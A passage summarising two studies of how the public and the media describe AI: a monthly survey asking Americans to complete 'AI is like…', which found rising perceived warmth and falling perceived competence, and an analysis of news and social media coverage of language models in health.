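These episodes come mostly from people who publish their opinions, who may not be typical. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They collected twelve months of answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and analysed 11,790 responses. The most common comparisons were with a tool, a brain and a search engine.

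The researchers used language models to score each answer. To measure how human-like an answer made AI sound, they tested whether "he" or "she" fitted the sentence better than "it". The share of human-like comparisons rose by 34% over the period. Perceived warmth, measured by how close an answer was in meaning to words such as "friendly", rose by 41%. Perceived competence, measured in the same way, fell by 8%, even though models improved greatly over those months.

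That decline probably reflects a change in what people compared AI to, rather than a belief that it was getting worse. They compared it less often to computers and search engines, and more often to friends, teachers and assistants. A friend sounds warmer than a search engine but less competent. Americans seem to have been getting used to talking to AI, which changed how they described it more than any particular release did.

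*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models in health, from December 2022 to December 2024. The tone was generally positive and became more so over the two years. Most items were about isolated cases and gave little wider context. Someone who reads about one impressive diagnosis and one dangerous piece of advice can't tell from them whether mistakes are becoming rarer.

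Neither study measured how fast people thought AI was improving, and both datasets end before R1, GPT-5 and Shumer's essay. The studies recorded gradual changes over a period in which commentators went from alarm about GPT-4 to saying that progress was stalling. The sharpest reversals of opinion may therefore have occurred only among the fairly small number of people who follow each release.
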